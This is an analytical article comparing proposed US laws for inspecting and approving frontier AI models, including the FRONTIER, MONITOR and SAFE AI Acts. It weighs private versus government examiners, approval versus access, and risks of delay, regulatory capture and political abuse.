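| European Commission, under Articles 91 and 92 | No | Documents and information needed to judge compliance | The model, including source code | Yes, by the AI Office or its experts | A fine of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

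## Proposed inspection laws for AI and the arguments over them

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The main disagreement is over whether government staff or private organisations should inspect the companies.

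Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills not passed by then expire, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs in the new Congress and may change the wording.

### Four federal proposals

The table includes an older Senate bill from 2025, because it would give officials unusually direct access to a model.

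| Proposal | Who examines the model | What happens before release | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private organisations licensed by the government | The government can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards | FAA delegation |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The developer needs approval | FDA or FAA approval, with private examiners |
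| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | The model must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | Resident bank examiners |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | The Energy Department, with some outside evaluators | The model must meet safety criteria | FDA or FAA approval |

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would have overridden some state laws, a provision that Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* called controversial. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November. Obernolte has not formally joined it. The change on state laws matters for inspection because a federal law that overrode the Illinois audits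 without requiring anything as thorough would let outsiders see less than before.

The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah, and two Democratic sponsors, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer. Under the act, government evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before it released them. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three and the delay its biggest problem.

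Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing in 2023, wrote the 2025 bill. It would require testing for any developer above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that the tests would cover the training data and model weights as well as the model's behaviour. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would let the Energy Department ask for the code, data and weights, and would set a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. That minimum is 13 times the FAA's maximum daily fine for a large company, but slightly less than the cost of leaving 25,000 chips idle for a day.

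### What the July text would require

The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows in detail how a law could work through private examiners. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for two kinds of check, and a developer's size determines which it gets:

- A yearly audit of whether the developer follows its own published safety framework. This applies to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years.
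- An assessment of whether the framework, the company's governance and its handling of risks are adequate. This applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period.

Both definitions require revenue. A company that spent $12 billion of its investors' money on a model for its own use, and sold nothing, would meet neither unless a parent company's sales counted towards the total. The text does address internal use, since a larger developer would have to explain in its framework how it decides whether to use a model internally.

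The text also has a weakness that mattered in the 737 MAX case. The regulator would write criteria for what counts as a "substantial modification" to a model, but each developer would describe in its framework how it decides whether it has made one. The definition covers significant changes in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing the weights or adding a feature. Further reinforcement learning on a model not used outside the company might not count, although it could make the model far more capable.

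The compute threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The regulator could raise it but not lower it. If the compute needed to match a given model halves at the rate Salvador cites, then after three years a developer could match a model trained at the threshold with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Congress would have to pass a new law to cover that developer.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also objected that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. That is a serious omission in an inspection law, since an informant told the FDA where to look at Ranbaxy.

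### Borrowed powers and new ones

Under the July text, a model is acceptably safe if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which is very close to the FDA's test for a drug. The text defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, by certain routes such as a cyberattack or help with a weapon. The FDA weighs benefits and risks for one use at a time, with trial results for both. An examiner under this bill would have to weigh benefits such as faster drug research and cheaper software against risks such as an engineered epidemic, without trial results for either.

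The private examiners resemble the people the FAA authorises to make findings on its behalf, but would work outside the developer. The emergency halting orders in the SAFE AI draft are similar to the FAA's power to suspend a certificate immediately.

Government evaluators who stay inside a company are more like bank examiners, or the resident inspectors whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants, than like FDA or FAA inspectors. The FDA has to finish each inspection with reasonable promptness, and the FAA's rule for applicants covers particular inspections and tests. Resident inspectors make the argument over unannounced visits largely irrelevant, because they can walk over to the team running a job and ask what it is without giving the company time to prepare.

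The draft's boldest provision would let the Commerce Department's testing centre require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. Neither the FDA nor the FAA has a comparable power; the FDA, for example, doesn't limit how quickly a company may discover drugs. To enforce limits on the pace of AI development, officials would need continuing records of compute, experiments and AI agents' work, long before there was a finished model to test.

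### The case for a legal right of access

Supporters argue first that a company can withdraw any access it gives voluntarily. When Jacobs and her co-sponsors released their outline, she said, "No industry gets to police itself". In the same announcement, Maloy argued for an outside check on companies' work before their systems go into wide use (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

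A law would also reach companies that never volunteered. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard, and wanted legislation to require them at every company. The strongest argument for making inspection mandatory is that a developer with something to hide is the least likely to invite METR in, so voluntary inspections tend to take place at the companies that need them least.

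Dario Amodei proposed a regulator modelled on the FAA in an essay in June 2026. His support is evidence that at least one large developer, Anthropic, thinks it could operate under one. It is weaker evidence that other developers could bear the cost, since Anthropic can afford a compliance department and a smaller rival may not be able to.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argued in a 2024 report that the FDA's system is valuable both for keeping dangerous drugs off the market and for producing information. Until 1962, American law did not require companies to show that a new drug worked. Once it did, companies ran trials they would otherwise have skipped, which gave the FDA results to check.

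That argument supports a duty to run tests more than a right to inspect. If a developer never tested whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, an inspector with full access would find no results. The inspector could report that the test was missing, but it would take a law to make the developer run it.

### Access without approval

People who argue about "an FDA for AI" often treat approval and inspection as one thing. A legislature can choose among at least four arrangements:

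1. Officials may look at the developer's work but have no special power over the release.
2. They may look, and may block a model they find dangerous.
3. The developer must give notice and wait for a fixed period, then may go ahead unless officials object.
4. The developer may not release the model until officials approve it.

The FDA already uses more than one of these arrangements. It inspects makers of dietary supplements without approving the supplements. A company needs the agency's approval to sell a new drug, but human trials fall under the third arrangement, in which the company submits its plans and may generally begin 30 days later unless the agency puts the trial on hold.

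The choice between the third and fourth arrangements matters most when the agency falls behind, because a backlog lets every model through under a notice rule but stops every model, including safe ones, under an approval rule. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one proposed framework, points out that a gate run by the Commerce Department's testing centre would constrain developers only as far as the centre's capacity allowed, and that the centre would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release.

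In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A power to block models is weak without access to the records behind them, because officials would have to decide mostly on the developer's word or wait for an accident.

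Aircraft makers hand over their calculations because they can't get a certificate otherwise. An AI law that gave inspectors access without requiring developers to get approval would lack that incentive, and would have to replace it with a heavy penalty for refusing inspectors, such as a complete ban on using the model.

### Drugs and aircraft stay the same

In their 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?*, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell warned that approval regulation would fit frontier AI badly if applied simplistically. They identified four problems: the product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms, the risks can spread beyond the users, and many companies shape a system before it reaches anyone.

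The first problem is that testing a model for approval may reveal little about how the version in use behaves. Every tablet in an approved batch contains the same molecule, but a model can behave differently when a customer gives it new instructions, connects it to a bank account or trains it further.

If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000, provided the patients resemble future patients. A developer that gets 3,000 harmless answers from a model can't draw the same conclusion about misuse, because attackers choose their requests deliberately and keep trying until one works.

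These are good reasons not to copy drug approval, but they are much weaker objections to inspection. An inspector who checks how much compute a run used, or how many people can open the weights, doesn't need to know the probability of a catastrophe. The spread of risks beyond users is a reason to inspect earlier, because a thief can steal the weights before any sale. Aviation offers a partial solution to the problem of modifications. A firm that wants to make a major change to someone else's certified aircraft design applies to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate, which covers the change and its effects on the rest of the aircraft. An AI law could similarly make the company that connects a model to a power grid responsible for showing that the connection is safe.

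### Officials could punish companies they dislike

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in 2026 that officials could use power over AI models against companies they disfavour. A president's appointees might send inspectors to one developer every month and leave its rival alone, or repeatedly fault a model whose answers annoyed them.

In August 2026 five Democratic senators, including Schiff, complained that the Trump administration treated new models from Anthropic and OpenAI unpredictably and judged national security risk by opaque standards. Their letter appears in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand. Schiff nevertheless introduced the bill that would require federal approval, presumably because he thinks a law would restrain officials more than the informal system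 has.

He may be right, but that depends on how the law is written. Officials already pressure developers through export controls, government contracts and private conversations, often without giving reasons. A statute could require officials to inspect every developer above the threshold on the same schedule, publish reasons for any order and answer an appeal within days. Those rules would make unequal treatment much easier to prove.

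Emergency powers are harder to protect from abuse, because an order to halt has to take effect before anyone can review it. A false emergency lasting two weeks could be enough for a developer to lose its lead. Approval powers are also more dangerous than inspection powers, because a hostile official can harm a company just by failing to act on its application, while a hostile inspector has to find or invent a problem.

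Private examiners would give only partial protection. Under the July text, an Under Secretary appointed by the Commerce Secretary would license them and could revoke their licences, so an administration that wanted a particular answer about one developer could put pressure on the examiner.

### The government lacks the people

The Commerce Department's testing centre has a budget of $10 million and would compete for staff with some of the best-paying companies in the world. It is not clear that the July bill would have helped. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argued that the bill would produce an "unprepared, underpowered office", with fewer resources than an earlier draft would have given the centre.

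Finding enough inspectors would be less of a problem for an AI regulator than for the FDA, because there are few companies to inspect. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs. Stationing six people at each, as METR does at Anthropic, would take 30 inspectors, about a seventh of the FDA's drug inspectorate, which has to cover thousands of plants.

Repeating 1 percent of the large training run in the earlier example costs about $4.3 million in computing. Doing that for ten such runs a year would cost $43 million, excluding inspectors' pay, which is more than four times the centre's whole budget.

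AI developers could pay fees to help fund their regulator. Drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992, and in fiscal 2025 the fee for a new drug application that relied on clinical data was about $4.3 million. The companies don't choose their reviewers, and Congress controls the programme. Critics still complain that the fees make the FDA too attentive to the industry, so an AI regulator would do better if its budget didn't depend on any one company's goodwill.

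### Review would hold up useful products

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the stricter 1962 drug law had more than halved the number of new drugs introduced each year, and that patients had lost more from the missing medicines than they had gained from avoiding bad ones. Other researchers disputed how much of the decline the law had caused. His basic point still holds, since delaying a product harms people who would have benefited from it, but they are hard to identify and regulators rarely get blamed for the harm.

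Delay would hurt AI developers more than drug makers. The FDA aims to finish reviewing a standard application for a wholly new drug within ten months of accepting it. At the rate Salvador cites, the compute needed to match a given model falls by more than half in that time, so rivals could overtake a model before its review ended. If a new model would raise a developer's annual revenue of $20 billion by a tenth, even a 30-day delay would cost about $160 million in sales.

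Nearly all of this is an objection to requiring approval. Inspectors can read logs and repeat segments of a training run while it continues, and they can check a list of accounts on any working day. The developer still has to save extra checkpoints and assign some engineers to answer questions, but it doesn't have to postpone a launch. The SAFE AI draft falls between inspection and approval. Its evaluators would test a model before the company first used it internally, which could delay engineers, who often want to use a new checkpoint on the day it finishes.

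### Inspection without standards becomes paperwork

Suppose a developer's framework promises to test each model for hacking ability before release. An auditor finds that engineers ran the test on 4 May and filed the score, so the company passes, even if the test consisted of ten easy questions. An auditor checking compliance with the framework has no reason to object, and the company has an incentive to write an undemanding framework.

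The yearly audit in the July text is open to this criticism. The regulator would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, which would help, but the developer would still write most of the content. The second check goes further by requiring the examiner to judge whether the framework is adequate. But there is no agreed measure of adequacy, so two competent examiners could reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

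One reply is that some of the most useful checks need no safety standard. An inspector can check whether a developer used more compute than it declared, or whether 47 accounts could open the model's weights when it reported 40. A false statement about either is a violation regardless of how dangerous one believes AI to be.

Another argument is that inspection can come first and help regulators learn what to require. The purpose clause of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill reflects this view by describing the programme as a way to give Congress empirical data for later decisions. The FDA's history partly supports this argument. Congress let inspectors into factories in 1938, 24 years before it required drug makers to follow good manufacturing practice. But it did not open prescription drug makers' records to inspectors until the 1962 law that imposed this requirement. Until then, FDA inspectors mostly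 looked at equipment and materials. An AI inspector who could look only at equipment would learn almost nothing.

### Government inspectors or licensed auditors

The argument for private examiners starts from the same lack of standards. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that Congress shouldn't simply pay the Commerce Department's centre to run the tests because adequate tests don't exist yet. It describes METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as small organisations that depend on whatever access they can negotiate, and predicts that a licensing system would draw money and talent into the science of measuring AI. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes this approach, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world results.

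The market's small size is a problem. If there are five customers, an examiner that loses one loses a fifth of its possible business, and every developer knows this. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent at this scale.

The July bill tries to protect examiners' independence by requiring licence applicants to disclose their funding, show that they are independent of the AI industry, submit their methods for approval and audit the independence of their own staff and leaders. An examiner could lose its licence if a model it had verified fell short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer didn't make. This gives examiners a good reason to scrutinise models carefully, but also a reason to recommend a correction for every possible problem, so that they can show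 they gave a warning if a model later falls short.

For the yearly audit, the developer chooses the auditor and may pay it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, such as shares, but the auditor may still hope to be rehired the next year. The examiners who judge adequacy would submit their reports by a secure method that protects trade secrets, and state attorneys general who opted in could receive the reports. Under the SAFE AI draft, the evaluators would work for the government, so the regulator would choose them and see their findings without waiting for a company to send them.

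An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, provides good evidence on who should choose auditors. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. For about half of the 473 plants in the study, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

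The researchers changed several things at once, so they can't say how much of the effect came from the random assignment and how much from the repeated measurements. It is also easier to measure smoke again than to repeat a judgement about a company's governance. Rechecking compute records and access lists is much closer to measuring smoke again. An AI law could keep private examiners but have the regulator assign them, charge every developer the same fee, and repeat a sample of the work without announcing in advance which sample.

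As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have given developers a defence in some injury lawsuits, and so a reason to seek out private examiners, but also a reason to choose the least demanding one. The Institute for Security and Technology instead wants liability for severe harms, with no blanket protection, so that companies face consequences for neglecting their other duties.

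The FAA's experience with Boeing supports some use of private examiners, but not relying on them entirely. Boeing's delegated specialists asked some of the right questions about MCAS but did not always pass their concerns on. An outside examiner does not depend on a supervisor at the developer for promotion, but sees less of the company's daily work than an employee does and may never hear an engineer admit that a test went badly.

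Another objection is that inspections could expose trade secrets. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, raised it in June against the "aggressive auditing regime" in the draft that became the FRONTIER Act. Using private examiners would increase the risk in one respect, because the law under which federal employees can be imprisoned for disclosing a company's secrets would not automatically cover them. Congress would have to extend that law, and might also have to bar examiners from taking a job with one developer soon after studying another's training methods.

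The regulator needs its own right of entry, no matter who does the routine inspections. If a developer shuts out a private examiner, the examiner can complain but can't ask a judge for an administrative warrant. The FAA could take back Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates in 2019 because it had kept both the legal power and some inspectors who could do the job.
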